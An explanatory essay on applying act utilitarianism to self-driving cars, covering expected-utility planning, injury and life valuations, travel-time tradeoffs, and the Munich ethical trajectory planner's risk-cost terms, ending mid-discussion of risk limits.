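# Act utilitarianism for self-driving cars: defining utility, reducing casualties and deciding when to stop

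## What would it mean for a car to follow act utilitarianism?

Act utilitarianism is the theory that an act is right if and only if no available alternative yields more total wellbeing. Philosophers developed it with human beings in mind, but a self-driving car, whose software steers and brakes without a person in charge, also chooses between alternatives. It does so many times a second, and some possible movements are more likely to hurt people than others. Its engineers have to write down, in some form, what makes one movement better than another. Act utilitarianism seems to give them a short answer, which is to choose the movement with the best consequences. On the road, that sounds like "minimise casualties".

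### The theory

Act utilitarianism is a form of consequentialism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* defines as the view that moral properties such as rightness depend only on consequences. This definition doesn't specify which consequences are good, so it would include, in the entry's example, a theory on which acts are right if they increase the number of goats in Texas. Utilitarians judge consequences by the total wellbeing of everyone the act affects. Jeremy Bentham, in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), approved or disapproved of every action according to its tendency to increase or diminish happiness. Henry Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), more exactly defined objectively right conduct as whatever produces the greatest amount of happiness on the whole, counting everyone whose happiness it affects. John Stuart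 Mill, writing between the two, held that some pleasures are better in kind than others. This disagreement matters little for driving, since death and injury are bad on all three accounts.

*Act utilitarianism* (Eggleston, 2014) gives the modern definition, that an act is right when nothing else the agent could have done would have led to more wellbeing overall, and wrong otherwise. The comparison covers only what the agent could do, so a car that can't avoid a collision still acts rightly if every other movement it could make would have been worse. It also depends on total wellbeing rather than the number of people who gain, so holding up thirty drivers for ten seconds each may be right if it spares one cyclist a broken leg.

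Rule utilitarians hold that an act is right if it follows the rules whose general acceptance would have the best consequences. Suppose a branch blocks the lane and the road has a solid centre line. An act utilitarian would cross the line if that would do more good than waiting. A rule utilitarian would follow whichever rule about centre lines would work best if drivers generally accepted it. J. J. C. Smart, in his half of Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism* (1973), objected that this is "rule worship", because someone who values rules for the good they do has no reason to keep one when breaking it would do more good. A rule utilitarian can write the exception into the rule, but Smart thought that adding every such exception would leave a single rule, "maximize probable benefit", which is act utilitarianism.

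### Expected utility

Nobody can know the consequences of an act in advance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Alice, who buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home. The bus crashes in a freak accident and the teenager dies. Alice's act was wrong if rightness depends on actual consequences, though few would blame her, and right if it depends on expected consequences. Smart called an act "right" if it does in fact produce the best results, and "rational" if it was likely to on the evidence the agent had.

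A car can only use expected consequences, because at the moment of choice it has nothing else. The instruction then takes this form:

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \in A} \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\,U(o)$$

Here *A* is the set of actions open to the car, *a* is one of those actions, and *o* is a possible outcome. *P*(*o* | *a*) is the probability of *o* if the car takes action *a*, and *U*(*o*) is the utility of *o*, a single number that is higher for better outcomes. For each action, the car multiplies every outcome's utility by its probability and adds up the products. The action with the highest sum is *a*\*.

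Take a car that comes up behind a cyclist on a two-lane road. It can stay behind for a minute until the road widens, squeeze past inside its own lane, or cross the centre line and pass with a wide gap. Let a minute's delay have a utility of −1, striking the cyclist −100,000, and a head-on collision −400,000. An uneventful pass has a utility of 0. With some invented but not absurd probabilities, the sums look like this:

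| Action | Chance of striking the cyclist | Chance of a head-on collision | Delay | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0 | 1 minute | −0.1 − 1 = −1.1 |
| Squeeze past | 1 in 20,000 | 0 | none | −5 |
| Pass wide | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | none | −0.1 − 0.4 = −0.5 |

On the clear road, the car passes wide. If the crest of a hill ahead raises the chance of meeting an oncoming car to 1 in 100,000, passing wide falls to −4.1 and the car waits. The car also waits on the clear road if delay is given no weight, because staying behind then scores only −0.1. In that case, the engineers have changed the value of a minute, while the road and the probabilities have stayed the same. The ranking depends on the relative size of the values, here 100,000 minutes of delay to one struck cyclist, so multiplying them all by ten would not change it.

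The hill example also shows why Smart insisted that the agent should maximise the probable benefit, rather than choose the action most likely to turn out best. A car that overtakes below the crest will nearly always do so safely and save a minute. Overtaking is still the worse choice when each outcome is weighted by its probability, because a crash is so much worse than a minute's wait.

Smart worried about where the probabilities would come from. He thought it meaningless to put a number on the chance of a new war, and he conceded that utilitarianism lacked a secure foundation without a theory of objective probability. Probabilities are easier to estimate in driving, because events such as overtaking happen often enough for engineers to count their outcomes. But *P* in the formula is still an estimate, and a car can maximise the sum correctly even when that estimate is badly wrong. If its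 sensors miss a pedestrian, it will assign no probability to hitting her. Smart would call an act irrational if the agent had calculated unscientifically, and for a car that criticism applies to the people who built and tested its sensors and models.

The formula alone does not make a car utilitarian, since a taxi company could set *U* to fares collected and run the same calculation. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019) point out in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* that the "utilities" a machine uses to represent preferences measure only what people prefer, which may rest on prejudice. For a utilitarian, utility is something valuable in itself. The car follows act utilitarianism only to the extent that *U* tracks the wellbeing of everyone its driving affects.

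### A standard or a procedure?

The formula can serve as a standard by which people judge driving, or as a procedure the software runs. Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, used this distinction to answer critics who called the theory impractical. They had shown, at most, that it is a poor method for making decisions, not that its account of what makes acts right is wrong. The classic utilitarians had made similar points. Bentham, for example, did not expect anyone to work through his calculus before every moral judgement.

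Railton (1984), in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and Morality*, named the two ideas. Subjective consequentialism is the view that one should try to work out the best act at each choice and then do it. Objective consequentialism is the view that an act is right if it would in fact most promote the good, however the agent came to choose it. (Effective Altruism Concepts, a reference website, uses "subjective" differently, for the view that the right act maximises expected value.) Someone who accepts the objective view may have good reason to reject the subjective one. Some emergencies leave no time to deliberate, so a person who cares about outcomes will train quick reactions in advance. The subjective view also leads to a regress, because before deliberating one would have to decide how long to deliberate, and before that how long to spend deciding it. Railton's solution is to have settled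 habits about how much thought a choice deserves.

Engineers face both problems in practice. They give the software a fixed time budget for each round of calculation, and they commonly add an emergency brake that triggers when an obstacle is too close, without comparing consequences. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (Goodall, 2014) gives the stopping time from 100 km/h as three seconds for a passenger car and eight seconds for a loaded tractor trailer, so a late answer is often useless.

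Philosophers disagree about how far to take this. Hooker, in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, holds that consequentialists should prescribe a decision procedure dominated by rules. Smart treated rules as rough guides for when there is no time to think, and wanted people to apply the utilitarian test itself whenever they deliberate. Many of the usual arguments for rules concern human failings. Eggleston lists the tedium of calculating every choice and people's habit of resolving uncertainty in their own favour. Software doesn't find calculation tedious and has no self-interest, but its manufacturer does have interests, and bad estimates are a problem for software as well as for people.

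So "a car that follows act utilitarianism" is ambiguous. A car with no utility function anywhere in its code might meet the standard, if its rules happen to produce the best driving available. A car that maximises expected utility at every step might fail it, if its probabilities are wrong. (Whether one should apply the standard to single manoeuvres at all, or to the whole way a car drives, is a further dispute.)

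### Where utility enters the software

In the classic design, a self-driving car runs a loop. Cameras, radar and often lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, feed a perception system that lists nearby objects with their positions, speeds and types. A prediction system then estimates what each object may do next. For example, a cyclist will probably stay on her path but may swerve round a pothole. A planner generates a set of trajectories, each a path with its speeds over the next few seconds, then scores them and sends the best one to the steering, motor and brakes. The loop starts again with new data a fraction of a second later.

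The terms of the formula belong to different parts of this loop. The set *A* contains the trajectories the planner generates, so no utility function can select the wide pass if the planner never generates it. *P* comes from perception and prediction. Goodall notes that a car that has correctly classified a pedestrian must still judge whether she is about to step into the road or is just standing on the pavement. *U* enters at the scoring step. Planners usually work with a cost function, where lower is better, and minimising expected cost is the same as maximising expected utility if cost is utility with the sign reversed.

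A typical cost function contains terms for clearance, progress, comfort and lane position. It therefore already sets a tradeoff between delay and danger, whether or not anyone thought of it as a moral choice. Some developers train a neural network to perform several of these steps together. If they train it by reward, the tradeoff is part of the reward function, which scores the network's driving during training, and is harder to identify in the finished system.

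### Three things to specify

Engineers would need far more than "minimise road casualties" to fill in the formula. They would have to specify what the car measures, how it achieves it, and when it must stop.

Woodgate and Ajmeri (2022), in *Principles for Macro Ethics of Sociotechnical Systems*, a review of 60 papers, found that anyone who builds an ethical principle into a machine must first define welfare, the good that the principle aims at. For a self-driving car, engineers could define welfare as fewer casualties, but that doesn't settle how many broken wrists equal a death, and it gives no value to reaching a destination. A car that never leaves the garage would get a perfect score if the engineers counted only the harm their own car does. It may score poorly if they count all casualties on the road, since its owner might drive another car instead, and drive worse than the software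 would have.

Even a clear measure of utility would not settle how the car should maximize it. The car also needs a model of what other drivers will probably do, and some accepted level of risk. Goodall describes the "flying pass", in which a driver approaches a stopped queue at speed and moves into a turn lane at the last moment. Until then, it looks exactly like the start of a rear-end collision. To guarantee safety, a car would have to dodge many such manoeuvres every day, which Goodall calls impractical and dangerous.

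Someone has to specify in advance when a car, or every car running the same software, must stop operating, because the formula always picks the option with the highest sum, even if every option is bad or the estimates are poor. A car with a failing sensor will keep selecting the best trajectory according to that sensor. Smart counted doing nothing among the alternatives an agent must weigh. A car's nearest equivalent is halting where it is, which can be the best option on a quiet street and among the worst in the fast lane of a motorway.

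### Crashes that no one can avoid

Public discussion of ethics and self-driving cars has focused on a different problem, in which the brakes fail and the car must hit one of two groups of people. It comes from the trolley problem, in which a bystander can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. Goodall answered the complaint that such cases are too rare to matter by arguing that ethical decisions arise wherever there is risk, and driving always involves risk. A car that crosses the centre line to give a cyclist more room shifts some of the cyclist's risk to its own passengers and anyone coming the other way.

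Roboticists use the term "inevitable collision state" for a position from which every possible movement ends in a crash. A car in traffic can't rule out such states and can only make them less likely through choices it makes well beforehand. An unavoidable crash is the extreme case on a scale of risk, where every action has a high probability of serious harm. Goodall points out that such a crash, as posed in the trolley problem, is simpler than ordinary driving in one respect, because it involves a single decision with known results, while a car on a normal street has uncertain information even about its surroundings.

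The small risks count for more because there are so many of them. With the invented figures above, a fleet that overtakes ten million cyclists a year would strike about 500 of them if it always squeezed past. If it always passed wide on a clear road, it would strike about ten cyclists and have about ten head-on collisions.

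## What should be counted as harm, and to whom?

On the invented overtaking figures, a fleet does better to pass cyclists wide than to squeeze past them, unless a head-on collision is more than 49 times as bad as hitting a cyclist. Comparing the two collisions requires a common unit for broken legs, head injuries and deaths. For an act utilitarian that unit is wellbeing, but a car can't observe wellbeing, so its engineers must choose a measurable substitute. They could use deaths, injuries weighted by severity, years of life, or money.

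These measures can rank two manoeuvres differently. Suppose a car must choose between X, with 0.010 expected deaths and no serious injuries, and Y, with 0.004 expected deaths and 0.20 expected serious injuries. In a thousand such emergencies, X would kill about ten people, while Y would kill about four and seriously injure about 200.

### Deaths and injuries

A car that counts only deaths picks Y, and would still pick Y if the 200 serious injuries became 900, because it gives injuries no weight. The measure is attractive because people rarely disagree about whether someone has died. But careful driving in a car park mostly prevents bruises and broken bones, and a car that counted only deaths would have almost no reason to drive that carefully.

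Crash researchers grade injuries on the Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS), which runs from 1 (minor) to 6 (unsurvivable) and mainly reflects the threat to life. One person often has several injuries, so the Maximum AIS (MAIS) records only the worst of them. Road safety statistics often count "MAIS3+" casualties, people with at least one injury at level 3 or above. This measure puts a crushed hand in the same class as a severed spinal cord, and it leaves out a closed fracture of the pelvis, which is level 2.

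The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) weights each level of injury as a fraction of a death. Economists derived the weights from research on quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs), which count a year in perfect health as one and a year in worse health as less. Each weight is the share of a person's remaining QALYs that a typical injury at that level destroys. The federal truck and bus regulator uses the same weights in its *Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration Crash Cost Methodology 2025* (2025).

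The table below lists them with sample injuries from the FAA's *Treatment of the Values of Life and Injury in Economic Analysis*, a manual for aviation economists. Each dollar figure is the weight multiplied by $14.2 million, the department's current value for preventing one death.

| Level | Sample injury | Fraction of a death | Dollar value | Expected harm of Y, in deaths, if its injuries are at this level |
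|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Minor | Sprained finger | 0.003 | $42,600 | 0.0046 |
| 2 Moderate | Concussion, unconscious for under 15 minutes | 0.047 | $667,400 | 0.0134 |
| 3 Serious | Several broken ribs, or a crushed hand | 0.105 | $1,491,000 | 0.0250 |
| 4 Severe | Ruptured spleen | 0.266 | $3,777,200 | 0.0572 |
| 5 Critical | Severed spinal cord | 0.593 | $8,420,600 | 0.1226 |
| 6 Unsurvivable | Injury that kills after more than 30 days | 1.000 | $14,200,000 | 0.2040 |

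If *w* is the weight of one injury, the expected harm of Y is 0.004 + 0.20*w*, while the expected harm of X is always 0.010. So X is better when

$$0.004 + 0.20w > 0.010, \quad \text{that is, when } w > 0.03.$$

X does less expected harm than Y if a serious injury counts as more than 0.03 of a death. At the official weight of 0.105, Y does two and a half times as much expected harm as X, so the car should choose X even though X kills more people. This answer would change only if the official weight were more than three times too high. In the table, Y does less harm than X only if Y's injuries are minor.

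Aviation accident reports often classify injuries only as serious or minor, so the FAA gives a "serious" injury the average weight of levels 2 to 5, which is 0.253. Level 3 on its own is also called "serious", and an engineer who used 0.253 for a level 3 injury would more than double its weight.

The two agencies also count multiple injuries differently. The US Department of Transportation applies one weight per person, for the worst injury, while the FAA tells its analysts to add up the values of all a victim's injuries. Under the FAA's method, someone with two critical injuries counts as 1.186 deaths, so a car would do better to kill her than to cause both injuries. That can't be right as a general rule, although some people might judge particular lives with such injuries to be worse than death. The single weight errs in the other direction, because sparing her the second injury counts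 for nothing.

The weights are also averages across different injuries. Several broken ribs and the loss of a hand are both level 3, but ribs usually heal. Crash records are even less detailed. US police use a five-letter scale called KABCO, which runs from K (killed) through "incapacitating" and "possible" injuries to O (property damage only), and the FMCSA has to convert those letters into MAIS levels statistically. A model trained on police records therefore relies on an officer's roadside impression of how badly each person was hurt.

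### Money

The $14.2 million comes from the version of the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) that took effect in March 2026. This value of a statistical life is the total people would pay for small reductions in risk that together prevent one expected death. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,420 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying, they would pay $14.2 million in total, and on average one more of them would live.

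Economists infer such figures mostly from wages, by estimating how much more employers have to pay for dangerous jobs. In 2013 the department averaged nine wage studies, whose estimates ran from about $7.2 million to $12.8 million in 2012 dollars, with a mean of $9.1 million. It has since raised the figure as prices and incomes have risen. The uncertainty doesn't change which of X and Y costs more, at $142,000 and $355,000, because the same number multiplies both. It matters when a car trades safety against something else, such as time.

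The figure rests on the US Department of Transportation's assumption that willingness to pay rises in proportion to risk, which the department warns fails for large risks. Someone on an ordinary income could not pay $7.1 million to remove a one-in-two chance of death, but that reflects how much money she has and is a poor guide to how much wellbeing she would lose. When a car must choose between two large risks to people, it can compare them by how bad injuries are relative to deaths, without using dollar values.

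Harm can also be measured by the financial losses that follow a crash. In the 1960s and 1970s, analysts valued a life by the victim's expected earnings, which would give a pensioner's life almost no value. Counting property damage and medical bills can also give odd results. In Goodall's example, a car hits a motorcyclist with a helmet rather than one without because his injuries will cost less. The FMCSA adds the loss of quality of life to the financial losses. It estimates that, in 2023 dollars, the average truck or bus crash costs $15.2 million if someone dies, $331,000 if someone is hurt and $49,000 if nobody is hurt. A fatal crash then counts as much as 46 injury crashes or 309 crashes without injuries.

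### Years of life

The measures so far treat every death alike. According to the Office of Impact Analysis' *Value of statistical life* (2026), guidance for Australian officials, the value of a statistical life is by convention based on a young adult with at least 40 years left to live. Most people on the road don't fit that description exactly. Life-years count how much life each person would lose, and QALYs also adjust for the quality of those years.

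British officials can use one value for a prevented fatality and another for a life-year, as Moore and Bateman describe in a study for the government. They also distinguish immediate dangers, such as traffic accidents, from lifetime risks, such as air pollution. Life-years are useful for comparing the two because air pollution may shorten many people's lives by a few months, and a count of deaths doesn't show how early each death came.

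For X and Y, the official weights already express an injury as a share of remaining life, so multiplying by the years a person has left converts the expected harm into years. If everyone at risk has 40 good years left, the expected loss is 0.4 years for X and 1.0 for Y, so the car should still choose X. If X instead endangers a child with 75 years left and Y endangers a pensioner with ten, the expected loss is 0.75 years for X and 0.25 for Y, so the car should choose Y. It should choose Y whenever the person X endangers has more than two and a half times as many years left as the person Y endangers.

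Counting life-years leaves out what a death does to other people. A man of 80 may have eight years left and a wife who depends on him. In principle a utilitarian would count her loss too, but a car has no way to detect it.

### What a trip is worth

A car that only minimises casualties would never leave the garage, however good its software became, because any trip carries some risk. During a trip, it would drive at 20 km/h on an empty street rather than 30 if that were slightly safer, and at 10 if that were safer still.

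Travel time is the obvious thing to weigh against the risk. In *Preparing a Benefit-Cost Analysis*, a presentation for the Department of Transportation, Riesenberg (2026) uses $21.80 for an hour of one person's time and $13.7 million for a statistical life, both in 2024 dollars. At these values, one death counts as much as about 628,000 hours of travel, or 72 years.

In the overtaking example, hitting the cyclist was treated as equal to 100,000 minutes of delay. By the official values, that is slightly less than one minor injury. If hitting a cyclist typically causes a serious injury, it should count as about 4 million minutes. Suppose a head-on collision is still four times as bad, at about 16 million minutes, and the probabilities stay the same. The risk of passing wide on the clear road is then equivalent to 20 minutes of delay, while waiting behind the cyclist is equivalent to 5, including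 the one-minute delay itself. The car should therefore wait, whereas under the invented values it should have overtaken.

But travel time is also a cost, and a car that stays at home avoids it. The utility function can justify a trip only if it gives arriving a positive value. Suppose a half-hour trip carries a 1-in-10-million chance of killing someone. The time costs $10.90 and the risk $1.37, so, leaving other costs aside, the trip is worth making if arriving is worth more than $12.27. In practice, a passenger makes this judgement when she orders the ride, and the planner takes the destination as given. But she may not consider the risk to people the car will pass, which a utilitarian would include.

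Arriving can be worth far more to people who can't drive. A sighted commuter may be swapping one car for another, while a blind passenger may be making a trip she would otherwise have given up. The US Department of Transportation (2024) has a standard way to value such extra trips. If the price of a ride falls from $40 to $10, she gains $30 on each ride she already took and about $15 on each new one, because she must value a new ride at somewhere between $10 and $40. The method relies on what people would pay, so it understates the benefit to a poor passenger, who may badly need to reach a hospital but be unable to pay more than a few dollars.

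Economists often convert comfort into time. In the same 2024 guidance, sitting rather than standing on a train is worth an extra $19.40 an hour, and changing vehicles counts as five extra minutes. Engineers could treat hard braking the same way. If a passenger dislikes one hard stop as much as a minute's delay, the stop is worth making whenever it cuts the chance of a death by more than about 1 in 38 million.

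Fear is harder to value. A car that squeezes past a cyclist usually does no physical harm, but the cyclist may be frightened every time. If she would gladly wait a minute to avoid the fright, it cancels the benefit of the minute the car saves, even before counting the risk of a collision. Engineers should be careful not to count fear twice, since what people pay to avoid a risk of death probably includes some of their dread of it.

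Driverless cars can also harm people who are nowhere near them. A heart patient can die because a stalled car blocks her ambulance. Cheap driverless taxis may lead people to cycle less, and since the department counts lower mortality from walking and cycling as a benefit, any rise in mortality from cycling less should count as a harm. Exhaust and noise affect residents, and an empty car driving to its next passenger produces both without helping anyone in the meantime.

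Official prices are an unreliable guide to some of these harms. Riesenberg gives values for sulphur oxides, nitrogen oxides and fine particles but none for carbon dioxide, because the department removed that value in May 2025. A utility function based on the official list would have stopped counting carbon dioxide that month, even though the gas does as much damage as before.

### Whose harm enters the sum

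Utilitarians count each person's wellbeing equally, so a passenger gets no extra weight for having bought the car. Pickering and Burnham (2022), in *Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making*, built this equal weighting into a simulated steering system. Their car must hit either a rigid barrier, which endangers its occupants, or a group of pedestrians, and it steers towards the lower predicted injury cost.

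Even if harm to each person is weighted equally, the car has to estimate that harm from different evidence for different people. For occupants, Pickering and Burnham predict how far the front of the car will crumple, using a model fitted to a 2010 Toyota Yaris. Up to 0.59 metres, the crumple zone absorbs the impact and the risk is low. For pedestrians, they use impact speed and data from past crashes. In one British sample of 108 crashes, about 11% of pedestrians hit at 50 to 60 km/h died. If either estimate is biased, the car will systematically favour one group despite the equal weights.

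A self-driving car may have the least information about the people in other vehicles. A child in the back seat of an oncoming car is often invisible from outside. The car's planner could assume an average number of occupants, such as the 1.52 per vehicle that Riesenberg uses, but it would need a much higher number for a bus.

People the sensors haven't detected are the easiest to leave out. A planner can include a pedestrian behind a parked van by assuming a small chance that somebody is there. If the chance that someone steps out and the car hits her at 55 km/h is 1 in 100,000, the 11% death rate implies about one death in 900,000 passes. At the official values, that risk equals about 41 minutes of travel time, excluding injuries, while slowing down enough to be able to stop in time would add a few seconds.

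Bentham thought animals' suffering mattered, and a utilitarian who agrees would give a dog or a deer some weight of its own. The US Department of Transportation counts the human injuries and property damage from collisions with wildlife but recommends no value for the animals.

### Age and health

Age affects how badly an impact injures someone and how many years of life they could lose. Pickering and Burnham identify age as an influence on a pedestrian's chance of survival but hold it constant, partly to simplify the ethics.

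These effects can favour opposite choices. Suppose a car must hit one of two women, aged 80 and 20, at the same speed, and the impact would kill the older woman with probability 0.30 and the younger with probability 0.10. A car that minimises expected deaths protects the older woman. But if the older woman has nine years left and the younger has sixty, the expected losses are 2.7 and 6 years of life, so a car that minimises lost years protects the younger woman.

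An act utilitarian has a direct reason to use both facts. If more wellbeing is at stake for one person than for another, ignoring the difference will sometimes lead to a worse outcome. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (2024) took a step in this direction when it voted 3–2 to publish guidance that valued the lives of under-18s at twice those of adults. In *New CPSC Guidance Will Double the Value*, Commissioner Trumka defended this on the ground that children are the nation's most valuable asset for the future. A utilitarian would also count the years of life that the child loses.

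The Commission withdrew the guidance in February 2026. In its Federal Register notice (2026), it objected that the evidence came from a few surveys about deaths from illness rather than from products, and that the value of a life would halve on a person's 18th birthday. These are good objections to a fixed factor of two, but they are weaker against life-years, which fall gradually with age. The Commission also cited the outcry in 2003, when the Environmental Protection Agency applied a "senior discount" to people over 65. Agencies have avoided the idea since.

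Health is a harder case for the utilitarian than age. On the official weights, a severed spinal cord destroys 0.593 of a person's remaining quality-adjusted life. If a car applied the same scale to someone already paralysed, her death would count as only 0.407 of a death. The car would then strongly avoid paralysing people, but it would also favour hitting people who are already paralysed rather than others. A utilitarian can reply that the weight may underestimate her wellbeing. But if she did have less wellbeing ahead of her, he would have to accept that her death counts for less, or find some other reason to reject that conclusion.

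The best utilitarian reasons against weighting harm by age and health are practical. A camera might distinguish a child from an adult by height, with some errors, but it can't detect a heart condition. The information would change the choice only in rare emergencies where different people are at risk and the options are close. But every older or disabled person who knew of the rule would have reason to be afraid whenever they walked near these cars. If the public rejected the cars because of the rule, any safety benefit would be lost. German law bans weighing people by personal features when a crash is unavoidable.

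The US Department of Transportation uses a single value for preventing a death, regardless of the person's age or income, and tells analysts not to adjust it for infants, disabled passengers or the elderly. An engineer could follow the same policy and still use age to predict the risk of a collision or death. Children run into the road more often, and older people cross slowly and are more likely to die when a car hits them. A car programmed to account for these risks would slow down outside both a school and a care home, even with every life valued equally.

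## How can a car calculate and minimise expected harm?

Once engineers have decided what counts as harm, the planner needs to estimate it for every trajectory the car might take. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), working in Munich, published a complete method for this, with open-source code, in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*. Their planner calculates the risk to each road user separately, then compares trajectories by the size and spread of those risks. Many of the details come from Geisslinger's doctoral thesis, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024).

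In each cycle, the planner generates a set of trajectories and calculates the risks of each. It sorts the trajectories into four levels of validity, scores those at the highest available level with a cost function, and carries out the one with the lowest cost.

### Estimating the risks

The planner builds its trajectories around a reference path along the middle of the lane. It combines several sideways positions with several target speeds, so one trajectory might move the car half a metre to the left at its current speed, and another might keep it in the centre while it slows down. Each trajectory lasts two seconds. Geisslinger found that longer ones took more computing time and did not significantly improve the results. At 50 km/h a car covers 28 metres in two seconds, so a trajectory usually ends before the car has finished overtaking.

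The planner then has to estimate where everyone else will be. A neural network called Wale-Net takes up to two seconds of a road user's past positions, the movements of others nearby and an image of the road layout. For every tenth of a second ahead, it predicts a most likely position and a two-dimensional normal distribution (a bell curve) around it. The probability of a collision at time *t* is roughly the part of that distribution that falls inside the car's own outline:

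$$p(t) \approx \int_{y_1}^{y_2}\int_{x_1}^{x_2} f_t(x,y)\,dx\,dy$$

Here *f* is the predicted density of the other road user's position, and the limits of the integral are the edges of the car. The planner also adds distributions for the other vehicle's front and rear to allow for its length.

Harm depends mainly on how abruptly a collision changes someone's speed. For road user 1 in a collision with road user 2, the planner derives this change from *u*, the speed at which they are moving relative to each other:

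$$u = \sqrt{v_1^2+v_2^2-2v_1v_2\cos\alpha}, \qquad \Delta v_1 = \frac{m_2\,u}{m_1+m_2}$$

where *m* is mass, *v* is speed and α is the angle between their directions of travel. Suppose a 1,500 kg car at 50 km/h runs into the back of a cyclist who is riding at 15 km/h and weighs 90 kg with her bicycle. Her speed changes by 33 km/h and the car's by 2 km/h.

A second formula turns the change in speed into a harm between 0 and 1:

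$$H = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,c_0-c_1\Delta v-c_{\text{area}}}}$$

This is an S-shaped curve that rises with Δ*v*. The researchers estimated its constants from American crash records using logistic regression, which fits such a curve to yes-or-no outcomes. The outcome was whether a crash caused an injury of level 3 or above (MAIS3+), so *H* is the probability of at least a serious injury. They fitted one curve for people in vehicles and another for vulnerable road users, who suffer more harm from the same change in speed. For vehicles, the constant *c*<sub>area</sub> depends on where the impact lands. Crashes on the driver's side looked worse in the raw data because every car has a driver and many have no passenger. The researchers therefore set the constants for the two sides equal.

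The risk to a road user is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm. If the car has a 1 in 50,000 chance of hitting the cyclist and *H* is 0.4, her risk is 8 millionths. The planner calculates about twenty such values per person over the two seconds and keeps only the highest, because adding them up would count the same possible collision many times. As a result, driving beside a cyclist for two seconds scores no worse than passing her at the same distance in half a second. Geisslinger accepts this as an approximation.

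### Scoring a trajectory

The full cost of a trajectory is the sum of its costs for risk, mobility and comfort. Mobility covers how far the car falls short of its target speed, and comfort covers things like hard braking. The risk cost has four terms of its own:

$$J_{\text{risk}} = w_BJ_B + w_EJ_E + w_MJ_M - \frac{w_B}{n}J_R$$

Each *w* is a weight that the engineers choose, and *n* is the number of road users, including the car itself.

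| Term | How the planner calculates it | When it is low |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes, *J*<sub>B</sub> | Average of everyone's risk | Total risk is small |
| Equality, *J*<sub>E</sub> | Average difference in risk between two road users, over all pairs | Everyone's risk is similar |
| Maximin, *J*<sub>M</sub> | Greatest harm anyone could suffer, raised to a power γ | The worst possible injury is mild, however likely it is |
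| Responsibility, *J*<sub>R</sub> | Each risk multiplied by that person's responsibility *r*, then added up | (The planner subtracts this term) |

Only the Bayes term is act-utilitarian. It weighs expected harm equally whoever suffers it, and it is lowest for the trajectory with the least total expected harm. The equality and maximin terms can both favour a trajectory with more total expected harm, and the responsibility term discounts harm to some people. Moral arguments support each of these three terms, but an act utilitarian would set their weights to zero.

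To assign responsibility, the planner works out the area each road user could legally reach in the time available. If a possible collision lies outside a cyclist's area, for instance because she would have to run a red light to get there, she bears some responsibility for it. An *r* of 0.5 removes half of her risk from the Bayes term. Drivers get a small *r* even if they do nothing wrong, because their vehicles bring more danger into traffic. The researchers leave the exact values open.

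The 2022 preprint misprints the formula. It both adds and subtracts the Bayes term, which therefore cancels, though the text shows that the researchers meant to subtract responsibility. It also omits the division by *n* that Geisslinger's thesis includes, which is more dangerous. Without the division, the Bayes and responsibility terms together give each person's risk a coefficient proportional to 1/*n* − *r*. With three road users and an *r* of 0.5 for the cyclist, that is −1/6, so the two terms would reward the car for putting her in more danger, which the researchers say they want to rule out. With the division, the coefficient is proportional to (1 − *r*)/*n*, which stays positive because *r* is always below 1.

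### Overtaking the cyclist

Suppose the car comes up behind a cyclist on a narrow road with an oncoming car in view. This table gives invented risks, in millionths.

| Trajectory | Car | Cyclist | Oncoming driver | Bayes | Equality | Bayes + equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass close | 1 | 8 | 0 | 3.00 | 5.33 | 8.33 |
| Pass wide | 5 | 2 | 4 | 3.67 | 2.00 | 5.67 |
| Stay behind | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 |

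If the car has to overtake, the Bayes term alone makes it pass close, because the total risk is 9 millionths, compared with 11 millionths for passing wide. Adding the equality term makes the car pass wide if the equality weight is more than a fifth of the Bayes weight.

Geisslinger ran an online survey to find out what weights people would choose. The 247 usable responses gave average weights of 53.5% for Bayes, 34.7% for maximin and 11.7% for equality. The equality weight is then 0.22 of the Bayes weight, so, leaving maximin aside, the car would choose to pass wide, but by a margin too small to rely on for the cyclist's safety. Most respondents were men in their twenties, and most were German. They chose between imaginary options with collision probabilities such as 20% and 80%, and their answers may not carry over to risks of a few millionths.

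Staying behind the cyclist has by far the lowest expected harm on both terms, so if nothing else counted, the car would stay there indefinitely. Compared with passing close, it prevents an expected 7 millionths of a serious injury. At the official US values for a serious injury and for travel time, that is worth about 29 minutes of one person's time, so the car should wait if the road widens in a minute.

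The Munich planner makes no such conversion. It penalises the gap between the car's speed and its target speed. For the simulations, Geisslinger set the weight of that penalty by experiment, as part of a baseline planner. The balance between safety and time, which affects almost every moment of driving, was therefore set by tuning, although a survey was used for the weights within the risk cost.

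The Bayes term also averages the risks, whereas an act utilitarian would add them up. The average ranks options the same way as the total when the planner compares risks to the same group of people, but it can rank them differently when the planner weighs risk against delay. For example, if the delay from staying behind adds 1 on the table's scale, and only the Bayes term and the delay count, staying behind totals 1.67 and passing close totals 3, so the car stays behind. If there are seven more people on the far pavement, all at no risk, the totals fall to 1.2 and 0.9, so the car passes close, although the cyclist is in exactly as much danger as before. Dividing by *n* is meant to keep the term in the same range however many people are around, but it also means that the cyclist's risk counts for less when there are more bystanders.

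### Limits and conflicts

Before comparing costs, the planner checks each trajectory against a maximum acceptable risk. If engineers set this limit at 6 millionths for any one road user, passing close would fail the check, even if it had the lowest total cost. The four validity levels, from lowest to highest, are physically impossible trajectories, those that lead to a collision, those that exceed the limit, and valid ones. When no trajectory is valid, the planner ignores mobility and comfort and minimises only the risk cost. The researchers don't give a value for the limit, but they suggest the safety of human drivers as a first indication.

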